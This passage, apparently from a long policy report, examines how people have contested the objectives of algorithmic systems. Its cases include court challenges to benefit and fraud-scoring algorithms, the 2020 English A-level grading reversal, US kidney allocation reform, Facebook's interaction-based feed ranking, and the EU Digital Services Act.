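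Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other recipients sued. They had many objections to the substance of the system, and court proceedings revealed that the software failed to account properly for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave many people too few hours of care. But they won in the state courts on inadequate notice, because the public announcement of the new rules had not properly explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an interim order protecting the claimants' care because they were likely to win on this point. The trial court struck the rule down in May 2018.

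The ruling helped everyone whose home care hours the algorithm set, including people who had never complained and whose records were accurate. It still allowed the state to distribute hours by formula if it announced the change properly. From January 2019, Arkansas used a different standardised assessment with set time allowances for particular tasks. No court had ruled on whether home care should aim to keep people safe at the lowest cost or to let them live as they wish.

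The Idaho case dealt more closely with the mathematics. The state used a formula to set annual service budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, based on an assessment of their needs. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state would not explain why and claimed the formula was a trade secret. Recipients sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and their case came to represent about 4,000 people. The court first barred the state from cutting budgets without proper notice, and the claimants obtained the formula.

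Idaho built its formula for setting benefit recipients' budgets from past spending records of such poor quality that it discarded about two-thirds of them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state had denied people due process. Recipients could not tell why their budgets had fallen, and the state's hearings did not reliably correct the formula's mistakes. The judge required the state to repair the formula, test it regularly, and improve its letters and hearings. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method with input from recipients.

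The judge began with a person's right to dispute their own budget, similar to the right in the Denver paving case, and ended up reviewing a formula that applied to everyone. The two lines of authority are less separate than they first appear, because a hearing cannot be fair if it applies an unreliable formula. But the judge only faulted how well Idaho estimated the cost of people's services. He did not decide that cost was the wrong thing to estimate, or that a budget should reflect how much a service improves someone's life. Idaho could therefore satisfy the ruling by using better data, much as an agency could resolve an ordinary appeal by correcting the person's file.

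### The Dutch fraud detection system

A Dutch court considered whether the state's reasons for using an algorithm called SyRI ("system risk indication") justified the intrusion into people's lives. SyRI combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The law allowed it to use many kinds of data about people, including their work, housing, education, debts and benefits. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell people that it had marked them as a risk.

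Civil rights organisations, a trade union and others sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government may interfere with that right only for a purpose the article lists, such as the country's "economic well-being", and only if the interference is proportionate.

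The state easily met the requirement of a proper purpose, since the judges agreed that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the government could use new technology to fight it. But the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system reached its results. The judges also worried that the system might discriminate by linking poverty or a migrant background with fraud, and they could not establish whether it did. They concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between the benefits of detecting fraud and the intrusion into private life.

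A ruling on proportionality resembles a challenge to a trade-off, because the judges decide how much privacy the state may give up for a given gain in fraud detection. The SyRI judges objected mainly to a lack of openness and safeguards, and did not set a limit on the trade-off that would apply to every system. A better-drafted law could supply both openness and safeguards. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Parliament has since passed another law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which critics call "Super SyRI".

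### The French family benefits score

A case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, comes closer to challenging an algorithm's objective. France's family benefits fund uses a risk score to choose which households to check for mistaken payments. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group leading the challenge, the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and calculates over 13 million scores.

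Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024. They asked the court to annul the fund's refusal to withdraw the scoring system, in an application that ANAS, a social workers' association among the claimants, has put online. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, and the 25 claimants now include trade unions, single mothers' groups and European rights organisations. They want the system banned and the case referred by the Conseil d'État to the EU Court of Justice, so that a ruling would apply across the Union.

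On 15 January 2026, the fund published the source code of a new model it had begun using that month. According to Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), the fund's annual account of its checks, the model identifies the households most likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Cnaf (2025), in minutes of its ethics committee, explains that the model uses two formulas because France began filling in people's income declarations automatically in March 2025. One formula covers earlier months and the other covers later ones, and both will remain in use until March 2027.

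The new code lets outsiders see how particular facts affect a household's score. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief that the original claimants filed on 30 January 2026, lists these effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk and one below 1 lowers it, other things being equal. In the formula for the later months, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits has an odds ratio of 2.9, which would raise a 5 per cent risk to about 13 per cent. An income of twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.4, which would lower a 5 per cent risk to about 2 per cent.

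Correcting the file can also raise a household's score. According to the committee's minutes, a household that twice reported its income as at least €150 lower than the figure on the form was 2.9 times as likely to fall within the model's target. The fund says such corrections are rare and usually mistaken. That may justify a closer look, but a family can then attract suspicion by rightly disputing the state's data.

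#### What the claimants dispute

The claimants raise data protection and discrimination, but their main argument, as ANAS reproduces it in a later brief, is that the processing is disproportionate to its purpose of fighting overpayments. They say the fund has not shown that scoring works better than other ways of choosing whom to check. With this argument, they dispute whether the state needs a profile of almost every family to fight overpayments, not the purpose itself.

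The claimants also argue that each score is an automated decision under the GDPR. The fund replies that a human decides whether to open a check, and says publicly that fewer than 1 per cent of all its checks use the model. This figure may understate the model's role, because 27.5 million of the 29.2 million checks in 2025 were automatic comparisons of records. The model could have selected up to about one in six of the others. The claimants add that inspectors receive files in order of their scores, and they quote the ethics committee as saying that almost all files in the top 1 per cent get checked. Minutes from November 2025 record a warning from committee members that a court could treat the process as automated, even with a person involved, if the score largely determines the result (Cnaf, 2025).

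Only the discrimination argument could lead the court to review the algorithm's objective. The claimants rely on an internal study from 2025, which they say found that single mothers, unemployed people, recipients of minimum income benefit and families with non-EU nationals were overrepresented in the top 5 per cent of scores compared with all recipients, under both the old model and the new one. The fund disputes the study's reliability. France's rights ombudsman sided with the claimants on discrimination in an opinion to the court in October 2025.

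In its defence, the fund said that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects those with no income less often. The claimants treat this as an admission. The way the benefits work helps explain the fund's position, because people whose entitlement depends on changing income, rent or family circumstances have more opportunities to receive the wrong amount. If overpayments are more common among them, a more accurate model will still select them more often. The court would then have to decide whether finding more overpayments justifies checking poor families more than others, a question that correcting the model's errors would not settle.

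The fund argues that every alternative would also disadvantage someone, since choosing households at random or by the size of their payments would put more pressure on other groups. But random checks would at least stop using signs of poverty as grounds for suspicion. In its November minutes, the ethics committee acknowledges that a debate on random checks will be hard to avoid.

The claimants could make another objection that does not appear in the January brief. The fund says its purpose is to pay everyone the correct amount, and its 2025 checks found that it owed recipients €409 million and had overpaid €1.27 billion. Yet the new model is designed to find only large overpayments. It would not select a household for being underpaid by €600, even though that underpayment fails the fund's own standard. In making this objection, the claimants would accept the fund's aim but challenge the proxy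 the model uses for it.

#### A new model in the middle of the case

The fund complicated the case by replacing the model. The claimants had challenged a refusal made in September 2024, when the old model was in use, and by late January 2026 they still hadn't received its code. If the court considered only the old model, the claimants might win a ruling on a formula that no longer selected anybody. Since 2021, claimants have been able to avoid this problem by asking the Conseil d'État to repeal a regulation that has become unlawful because circumstances changed after its adoption. The January brief adds this request as a fallback.

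This problem will recur with algorithms, because institutions can retrain them much faster than courts decide cases. It is less serious when a claimant challenges the objective, which may stay the same between versions. The French claimants were able to argue that the new model overselects the same groups as the old one.

La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling by early December, so it is still unknown whether the court will treat the effect on poorer families as a fault in the system or as an acceptable consequence of checking payments.

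### Do courts ever change the aim?

These cases largely support the view that courts correct procedures, sometimes correct proxies and rarely change aims. After losing, Arkansas could still ration care, Idaho could still limit budgets and the Netherlands could still search for fraud. The claim about proxies needs some care, because the judge in Idaho dealt with bad data and unreliable estimates, which are faults in pursuing a target. The Universal Credit ruling is a better example of a court correcting a proxy, though the mismatch between monthly earnings and the measure of them was obvious without statistics.

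Past cases may understate what courts would be willing to do. Lawyers choose the arguments most likely to win, and a lawyer whose clients are losing their carers has good reason to argue about a missing notice before arguing about what makes a good life. The Arkansas claimants had evidence of serious faults in the algorithm, but the court could protect them without ruling on all of it. A few well-known victories are also weak evidence of how often claimants lose.

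A challenge that wins on procedure can still obstruct an algorithm's aim in practice. A court may protect people's existing care or budgets while the case runs, and officials who have to publish a formula may find it hard to defend. Governments sometimes abandon the system, as the Dutch did with SyRI. But they can also reintroduce the policy after fixing the procedure, and a court that objected only to the procedure will have little reason to stop them.

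In the Pergau dam case, the judges could reject the government's aim because a statute set a different one. A law that makes people's wellbeing the goal of government, as one in Wales does, might therefore let citizens enforce that goal.

### A wellbeing duty in a Welsh court

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to pursue sustainable development, which it defines as improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (Stokes and Smyth, 2024) describes how the Act works. It sets seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a Wales of cohesive communities. Each public body covered by the Act (48 in 2024, including ministers, councils and health boards) must publish its own "well-being objectives", designed to maximise its contribution to every goal, and take all reasonable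 steps to meet them.

The objectives the Act refers to are written priorities, not formulas, and it doesn't require anybody to calculate a wellbeing score. But it is the closest British courts have come to judging a public decision against a general duty to improve people's wellbeing.

The first test came when Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a school in the Upper Afan Valley. Opponents argued that the council had not properly considered how the closure would affect the community, and one of them sought permission for judicial review under the Act. The High Court refused permission in March 2019.

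Accounts differ on why the court refused permission. The BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* (2019) quotes the judge, Mrs Justice Lambert, as saying that the Act arguably only prescribed a high-level duty that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She added that the duty applied to a class of people rather than to individuals, so judicial review was not the right way to enforce it. Oldham (2019), a barrister who represented the council, reported that the court assumed in the claimant's favour that she could bring such a claim, but refused permission because the council had complied with the Act.

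The BBC also reports that the judge found the closure "not inconsistent" with the council's published objectives, so the accounts agree about compliance. They disagree about whether she rejected the whole idea of enforcing the Act in this way or left it open. Stokes and Smyth cite the BBC for her remarks, not a published judgment. Either way, the decision came at an early stage of one case and would not bind later courts.

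Each reason creates a different difficulty for someone like Marta. If the duty is owed only to people in general, no individual can enforce it, which resembles the American court's answer to the Denver landowners. If she can bring a claim but the court asks only whether the city acted consistently with its own objectives, the city has written the standard it is judged by. A council can usually find a published priority that supports its decision. For example, it might close a small school to improve education and accept some harm to the local community, and the Act does not rank these goals.

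#### Which parts of the Act could a court enforce?

The claimants' barrister, Rhodri Williams, told the BBC that a law that individuals could not rely on was "virtually useless". Stokes and Smyth acknowledge that three High Court judges in two cases had considered the Act unenforceable through judicial review, and that no court had enforced it when they wrote. But they argue that critics are wrong to treat the Act as a single vague promise, because it contains several kinds of duty.

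The duty to set and publish objectives is the clearest, because a court could easily tell whether a council had published them. Public bodies must also take account of five ways of working: long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and the involvement of other people. Courts routinely enforce duties to consider something. If Marta's city were in Wales and had never thought about what happened to applicants after twelve months, she could argue that it had ignored the long term. She could make a similar argument if the city had chosen life satisfaction as its measure without involving any older residents.

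Such a claim would force the city to consider its time horizon, but not to change it. Stokes and Smyth note that a public body normally decides for itself how much weight to give a relevant consideration. It can give the consideration no weight if that is rational. The city could therefore discuss the long term, record that it had done so and keep counting twelve months.

The duty to take reasonable steps gives Marta a slightly better basis for a challenge. Stokes and Smyth suggest that a court could judge a public body against its published plans. Suppose the city had promised to give priority to its loneliest and least satisfied residents, then adopted a ranking that regularly passed them over. Marta could argue that the ranking contradicted the city's plan. She would need to show a flagrant breach, because courts give public bodies wide discretion over what is reasonable. If the city had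 promised only to increase residents' total wellbeing, it could answer that the ranking did so.

Stokes and Smyth also point out that the legislature chose not to exclude the courts, and they think judges may find more enforceable content in the Act as practice develops. Their reading is persuasive for the duties to publish and to consider, which resemble duties judges already enforce elsewhere. It is more speculative for the seven goals, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how a court would treat a public body that met some of the goals and failed others.

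#### The Future Generations Commissioner

The Act relies more on supervision than on litigation. It created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, monitors their progress and can review whether a body is protecting the ability of future generations to meet their needs. After a review, she can recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative, and it must publish its response. The commissioner can therefore question an objective that a judge would leave alone, without finding that anyone broke the law, but she cannot overturn it.

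A citizen also cannot count on the commissioner's help. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time of the school case, took legal advice and decided not to intervene. She told the BBC that she might not agree with all the arguments or conclusions, but that the case was at an early stage, would not set a precedent and would use some of her limited resources.

Opponents of a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport had hoped to use the Act in court if ministers approved the road, but the school ruling made such a challenge look less likely to succeed. Howe had already opposed the road at a public inquiry, but the inspector recommended building it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost, so the opponents never needed to go to court. He said that he also gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had.

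## What has pressure outside the courts changed?

Mark Drakeford cancelled the Newport motorway without a court ordering him to. People who object to an algorithm can also work outside the courts, using consultations, newspapers and demonstrations to press the ministers, committees or companies that control it. A minister, unlike a judge, can drop an objective simply because it is a bad one.

### What happened in 43 disputes

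The broadest evidence comes from the study by Pi and colleagues. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the news and two earlier academic studies, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer added to their categories. One researcher coded every case, and two others each recoded half of them. The coders disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found more sources, and settled these by discussion.

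The coding distinguishes five things that people contest: a system's individual outputs, its design, the use of AI in that setting at all, the practices of the institution behind it, and infrastructure such as data centres. Most disputes have more than one code. No code isolates objectives, but design comes closest, and it applies to 24 of the 43 disputes. Ten more contest the use of AI in a particular setting without contesting the design. A count of the outcomes in the study's appendix, with each dispute entered once under the biggest change to the system, gives these results:

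| Outcome by 2026 | Design contested (24) | Use contested, but not design (10) |
|---|---|---|
| The institution dropped the system or the disputed feature | 13 | 2 |
| It repaired the system | 3 | 0 |
| Only wider policies or practices changed | 2 | 4 |
| Nothing much changed, or the dispute was still open | 6 | 4 |

These figures probably overstate how often pressure works, because the sample favours high-profile disputes. Pi and colleagues also took some of their cases from a study of how institutions come to abandon algorithms, so abandoned systems were more likely to enter the sample. Dropping a system does not always help the people it has already harmed. Only five of the 24 design disputes brought anyone compensation or restored what they had lost, and none of the other ten disputes did.

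The design code also covers many problems unrelated to objectives, such as a chatbot that gave harmful advice about eating disorders. Two of the 24 cases concern objectives more clearly. In New Zealand, the health service used a score that ranked people waiting for surgery partly by ethnicity, to offset existing inequalities. Critics called this discriminatory. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in August 2024 and said that clinical need should come first. Public pressure had changed a trade-off by removing a weight meant to help disadvantaged groups. In Jordan, a cash assistance programme ranks households by proxies for poverty such as their utility consumption. Human Rights Watch documented poor families whom the ranking had misclassified, but the government made only minor adjustments.

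Institutions usually resisted at first. Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six types. Some denied responsibility, as the software company Workday did when it said that employers, not its screening tools, made hiring decisions. Others denied or played down the harm, tried to block the challenge on legal grounds, defended the algorithm as the best option available, or kept its workings secret. The sixth response was to make small concessions or to make them slowly. By 2026, for example, Idaho had still not fully carried out its 2017 settlement over care budgets.

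The study also identifies five factors that shaped the outcomes. Challengers did better when the harm was concrete and traceable to somebody's decision, when they formed a visible coalition, when the institution had a cheap alternative ready, when someone could enforce a promise, and when they framed single incidents as part of a pattern. Strength in one factor could not make up for weakness in another. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. Employees later protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, but failed because its terms prevent Google from withdrawing. Pi and colleagues drew these factors from disputes whose outcomes they mostly knew already, so the list is a plausible explanation that nobody has yet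 tested on new cases.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that decide which university most English 18-year-olds can attend. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of Covid, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. According to Economics Observatory, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Ofqual to ensure as far as possible that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". The aim was to keep an A worth the same from year to year, and the national distribution constrained whatever method Ofqual chose.

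Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the grades. It took the school's results in that subject from 2017 to 2019, adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had, and assigned grades from the top of the ranking down.

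Suppose 10 per cent of a school's history students had earned an A*, the highest grade, in those three years, and this year's 20 students had similar earlier results. The model would give an A* to the top two. If their teacher had recommended five, the other three would get a lower grade, however good their work was. A school could also do worse than its own record. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes a school where 12.5 per cent of entrants in a subject had previously achieved an A*, but the model lowered the top grades because of this year's students' earlier exam results. For very small classes, the model relied wholly or partly on the teacher's grades. This tended to help private schools, which have more small classes.

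Students received their results on 13 August. Nearly 40 per cent of the grades, about 280,000, were lower than teachers had recommended. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable".

Some of the students who complained had received grades that were wrong by the model's own standard. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* identifies very able students at schools with more average intakes as particularly at risk. If such a student would have earned an A* in the exam and the model gave her a lower grade, the model had made an error. Other students challenged the model's objective. They argued that nobody should lose a grade because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done, or that keeping national results level did not justify the harm to them.

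Ofqual had planned for the first kind of complaint. Its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) says that appeals after the results were essential for students whose grades the model might have got wrong. But only a school could appeal on a student's behalf, and only on limited grounds, such as an error in the data or evidence that the school's past results were a poor guide to that year's class. Two days before the results, Williamson also allowed appeals based on a student's mark in a mock exam. Students could also sit the real exam in the autumn, after most university courses had begun. On 15 August, Ofqual published its rules for mock-exam appeals and withdrew them within hours.

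By then students were demonstrating outside the Department for Education, and lawyers were preparing claims. Scotland had also set an awkward precedent on 11 August, when ministers restored the grades its exam authority had lowered. The authority had changed more than a quarter of teachers' grades for Highers, the Scottish equivalent of A levels, according to Tes' *A level results 2020* (2020). England followed on 17 August, four days after its results came out. Every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

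### Why it was easier to change every grade than to hear every appeal

Deciding an appeal properly would have meant estimating how a student would have done in an exam she never sat. Schools had held mock exams under different conditions, and some had held none. There could have been hundreds of thousands of appeals to decide in the few weeks before universities filled their places. The teachers' grades were already on file, and picking the higher of two grades required no new evidence. Pi and colleagues give this ready alternative as one reason the dispute ended so fast.

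Appeals could not have succeeded in large numbers without defeating the objective of keeping the national grade distribution close to its 2019 level. A and A* grades made up 25.2 per cent of the total in 2019 and 38.1 per cent after the reversal, according to Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* (2020). To keep the share at its 2019 level, exam boards would have had to withhold about a third of those top grades. Upholding most appeals would have abandoned the objective one student at a time, while the protests would probably have continued if reviewers had rejected most appeals. The government therefore had to defend the objective or drop it.

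Dropping the algorithm also created no obvious losers. No student's grade fell because another's rose, whereas Ingrid loses her place when Marta wins her appeal. The drawbacks were less visible. Universities suddenly had more applicants with the required grades, and ministers had to lift their cap on student numbers. Results rose more in some subjects than in others, which Ofqual described as accidental. People who had taken A-levels in 2019 now had to compete with students who had been graded more generously.

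The protests restored the grades of nearly everyone the model had marked down, and Ofqual never used the model again. But the protests did not end the policy of keeping grades comparable between years. After exams resumed, Ofqual brought results down in stages, and by 2023 they were close to the 2019 level again.

### Life years and the American kidney list

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, ran the American system that matches donated organs with patients. In the early 2000s, the system allocated kidneys mainly by how long each patient had been on the waiting list. This gave patients a reasonably equal chance, but a kidney that could have worked for decades might go to someone with only a few years to live. The UNOS board asked for a review in 2003.

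By 2007, the committee in charge was considering a plan to rank patients by "life years from transplant", which is how long a patient would live with a particular kidney minus how long the same patient would live on dialysis, the treatment that does some of the kidneys' work. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), a consultation paper from the national transplant network that UNOS managed, gives the example of a typical 55-year-old with diabetes, who was estimated to live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without, a gain of 3.6. The full formula counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients on dialysis reported a lower quality of life.

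The committee also considered limiting the years it counted, which later caused so much trouble for British liver patients. It tested limits of 10 to 30 years but rejected the idea because people often live long after a kidney transplant. Without a limit, the plan put older patients at a disadvantage instead.

The committee presented the plan at a public forum in Dallas on 8 February 2007. About 200 people attended and another 150 joined remotely, according to Transplant Headquarters' *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007). David Robinson, a scholar who later wrote a book about the dispute, describes the forum in a panel discussion published by Hendrix (2023), in *Voices in the Code*. A chart showed who would gain and who would lose. People in their twenties would receive 23 per cent of the kidneys instead of 7 per cent, and the share for people in their fifties would fall by about half.

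One of the speakers was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, so his kidneys had lasted longer than they might have. He said the plan would punish him for this, because he would have had a better chance of a transplant if he had needed one when he was younger. He was disputing whether the system should maximise years of life at all.

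#### From maximum benefit to a compromise

The committee dropped the pure life-years plan. According to its 2008 paper, this plan would have gained more years of life than any other it had examined, but would have sharply reduced transplants for older people. Patients had also asked for a way to gain priority as they waited. The committee's next proposal therefore combined expected gain with time on dialysis. Apart from extra points for patients whose immune systems would reject many kidneys, the score was:

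score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × life years gained + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis

D measures the quality of the kidney, from 0 for those likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. Suppose Ana would gain ten years of life from a transplant and has been on dialysis for one, while Ben would gain four and has been on dialysis for six. For the best possible kidney, Ana scores 8.2 and Ben 4.4. For the worst, Ana scores 1 and Ben 6. Anyone who read the formula could see that, for the best kidneys, one extra year of life counted as much as four years on dialysis, and could argue for a different ratio. The committee expected people aged 65 or over to receive 8.5 per cent of kidneys under this plan, compared with 12.2 per cent under the existing rules.

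This version was not adopted either. In 2011, the committee suggested giving 20 per cent of kidneys to patients based on how long the kidney was likely to last and how long the patient was likely to live (OPTN, *Kidney Committee Update*). For the other 80 per cent, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. The committee estimated that the plan would shift more than 1,100 kidneys from older people to people aged 50 or under. Lainie Friedman Ross, a medical ethicist, told American Medical News (2011) that this was discrimination. Dr Formica defended the plan, saying it was ageist to deny a young patient a young kidney and condemn them to needing a second transplant later.

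The committee received 264 comments in the public consultation. Those from transplant professionals were more favourable than those from patients, their families and the general public, according to OPTN (2011). The American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, wrote that its foremost concern was to get the maximum benefit to society from the available kidneys. The committee abandoned age matching without a court case. Its chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that the Justice Department had warned that age matching might be illegal, "so we dropped it".

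The board approved a compromise in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant, as calculated by a formula. For most other kidneys, waiting time still matters most. Eidelson (2013) reports the committee's estimate that the plan would add 8,380 years of life annually, and notes that critics considered this version age discrimination too.

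The new rules also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list much later. The board had rejected this change in 2003, and a doctor named Callender asked for it at a hearing in March 2005 (American Medical News, 2005). The change mattered especially to Black patients, who tended to join the list later because they had poorer access to specialists. Robinson says transplant rates for different racial groups moved closer together after 2014.

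#### How much did the public change?

Robinson argues that the public had real influence, because the experts had wanted to maximise total benefit and got something very different. Some of them are still angry. The head of UNOS was less impressed by public participation, comparing it in an email that later became public to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. The evidence supports Robinson on the decision to drop the pure life-years plan, since the committee cited public feedback as a reason. It is weaker for the later changes, because federal rules required fair access to organs and the Justice Department had ruled out age matching.

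The debate also left out some of the system's largest inequalities. A patient's chance of getting a kidney could be several times higher in one state than in another, but Robinson found little about geography in the committee's documents. The geographic boundaries came under serious pressure only in 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the rules for lungs. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that UNOS then replaced the fixed boundaries with a radius around each donor's hospital.

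### Who could use each channel, and how fast did it work?

| Channel | Who could use it | How fast it worked | Remedy for people already harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Anyone who heard about it and had the time | Years, in the kidney case | None directly |
| Expert committee | Its members, and people able to get their attention | 11 years from the kidney review to the new rules | Earlier dialysis counted for patients still waiting |
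| Press | People with a story that journalists wanted to tell | Days for A-levels, much longer for livers | None without a decision by someone else |
| Protest | Large groups harmed at the same time | Four days, with help from the press and the threat of legal action | Restored grades, once ministers gave way |
| Ministers | Few people directly, though ministers worry about voters | Days, once they decided to act | Restored grades for a whole year group |

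Anyone could in principle take part in the consultation, but who did depended largely on luck. Grawe heard about the Dallas forum through a patients' group, and another activist heard about the process from his kidney doctor, who sat on the policy committee. People who were too ill or too poor to fly to another city for a meeting were at a disadvantage, though they could sometimes join by phone.

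A consultation is also of little use if people cannot tell how a proposal would affect them. Ofqual held one in April 2020, but no student could know then which grade the model would give her in August. Almost eight years before the new kidney rules began, Grawe saw how a proposal would affect people his age. Robinson thinks the clear charts and plain summaries helped public debate more than releasing the data alone would have.

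The slowness of the process was a serious drawback. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place during the decade it took to agree on a new one, and patients who died in those years did not benefit from the compromise. But the participants had time to influence one another's views of what was fair, and the committee could test more than 30 versions of the rules. In August 2020, ministers had to choose between two existing sets of grades, with no time for a debate about how much comparability between years mattered.

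Marta's position has something in common with both disputes. If the city sends its 500 refusals on the same day, a newspaper could easily find a dozen people with similar stories. But many of the applicants are frail and have never met one another, so they would struggle to organise a demonstration. Even if the council wanted to give way, it has only 100 places, so it could not give every applicant the better of two results, as ministers could in 2020.

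## Can users contest what a platform optimises for?

Unlike Marta's councillors, the companies that rank social media posts don't have to face voters, and they don't send refusal letters. A feed shows a user some posts first and others never, so she rarely learns of a decision she could object to. But Facebook once changed its ranking, citing its users' wellbeing, and leaked documents show who disputed the change and how far they got.

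### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed, the site's personalised stream of posts, would favour exchanges with friends and family. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* that the feed would be "less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

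The stated aim was wellbeing, and the proxy was a weighted count of interactions. In the point system Hagey and Horwitz describe, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. CBS News gives slightly different values, with only 15 points for a comment without a picture, video or link.

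Suppose 150 people like a photograph of a new baby and five write significant comments. Before any multipliers, the photograph earns 300 points. A post insulting another party's voters gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 significant comments, many of them furious, and earns 1,120 points. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. That change would lower the insulting post's total to 920, still about three times the photograph's, because most of its points come from comments.

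Facebook's researchers soon found problems of this kind. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was spreading misinformation and violent content. Political parties in several countries told the company that they had changed what they posted, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. But users also found posts from close friends more meaningful, and the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

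In Facebook's defence, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them. A spokeswoman told CNN that the new metric was no "sea change" and that Facebook had researched and tested it. However, an internal note shows that staff put together the first version in just over a month.

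Stone's point is reasonable, but the researchers were making a narrower claim about which posts the ranking rewarded, and they had good evidence for it. The documents contain less evidence about wellbeing. The research that Hagey and Horwitz describe dealt with anger, falsehoods and the quality of people's feeds, which doesn't establish whether users' lives got better or worse. Facebook judged the change largely by interactions and daily users, which couldn't establish this either.

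### Who was able to dispute the points?

Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, made the clearest challenge. In late 2018 he emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He accepted the aim of promoting such interactions but disputed the measure Facebook used for it. BuzzFeed also had money at stake, since its traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year. Leading Republicans complained to Facebook executives in person, and European parties spoke to the company's researchers.

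Facebook's own data scientists came closest to changing the target when they proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to pass along in long chains of reshares. Facebook removed the boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. When the team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to a colleague's memo he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. This made that disputed proxy the test for any fix, much as the statisticians who revised the liver score compared versions with a model that stopped at five years. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

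Ordinary users had no comparable access. Facebook surveyed them but did not tell them how many points a comment earned, so they could not argue that 30 was too many. Most people could not learn the weights until the leak in 2021, more than three years after the change.

### Two tracks in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, would have given Peretti another place to complain. It deals with individual decisions and ranking systems separately.

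Articles 20 and 21 cover individual decisions. If a platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform cannot decide the complaint using software alone. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decision does not bind the platform.

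The European Commission has counted about 165 million challenges through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and says the platforms reversed almost 30 per cent of the decisions. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

None of this applies to ordinary ranking. If a platform shows a woman's post to few people because its system predicts the post will attract few comments, the platform has not accused her of breaking a rule, so she has no decision to appeal.

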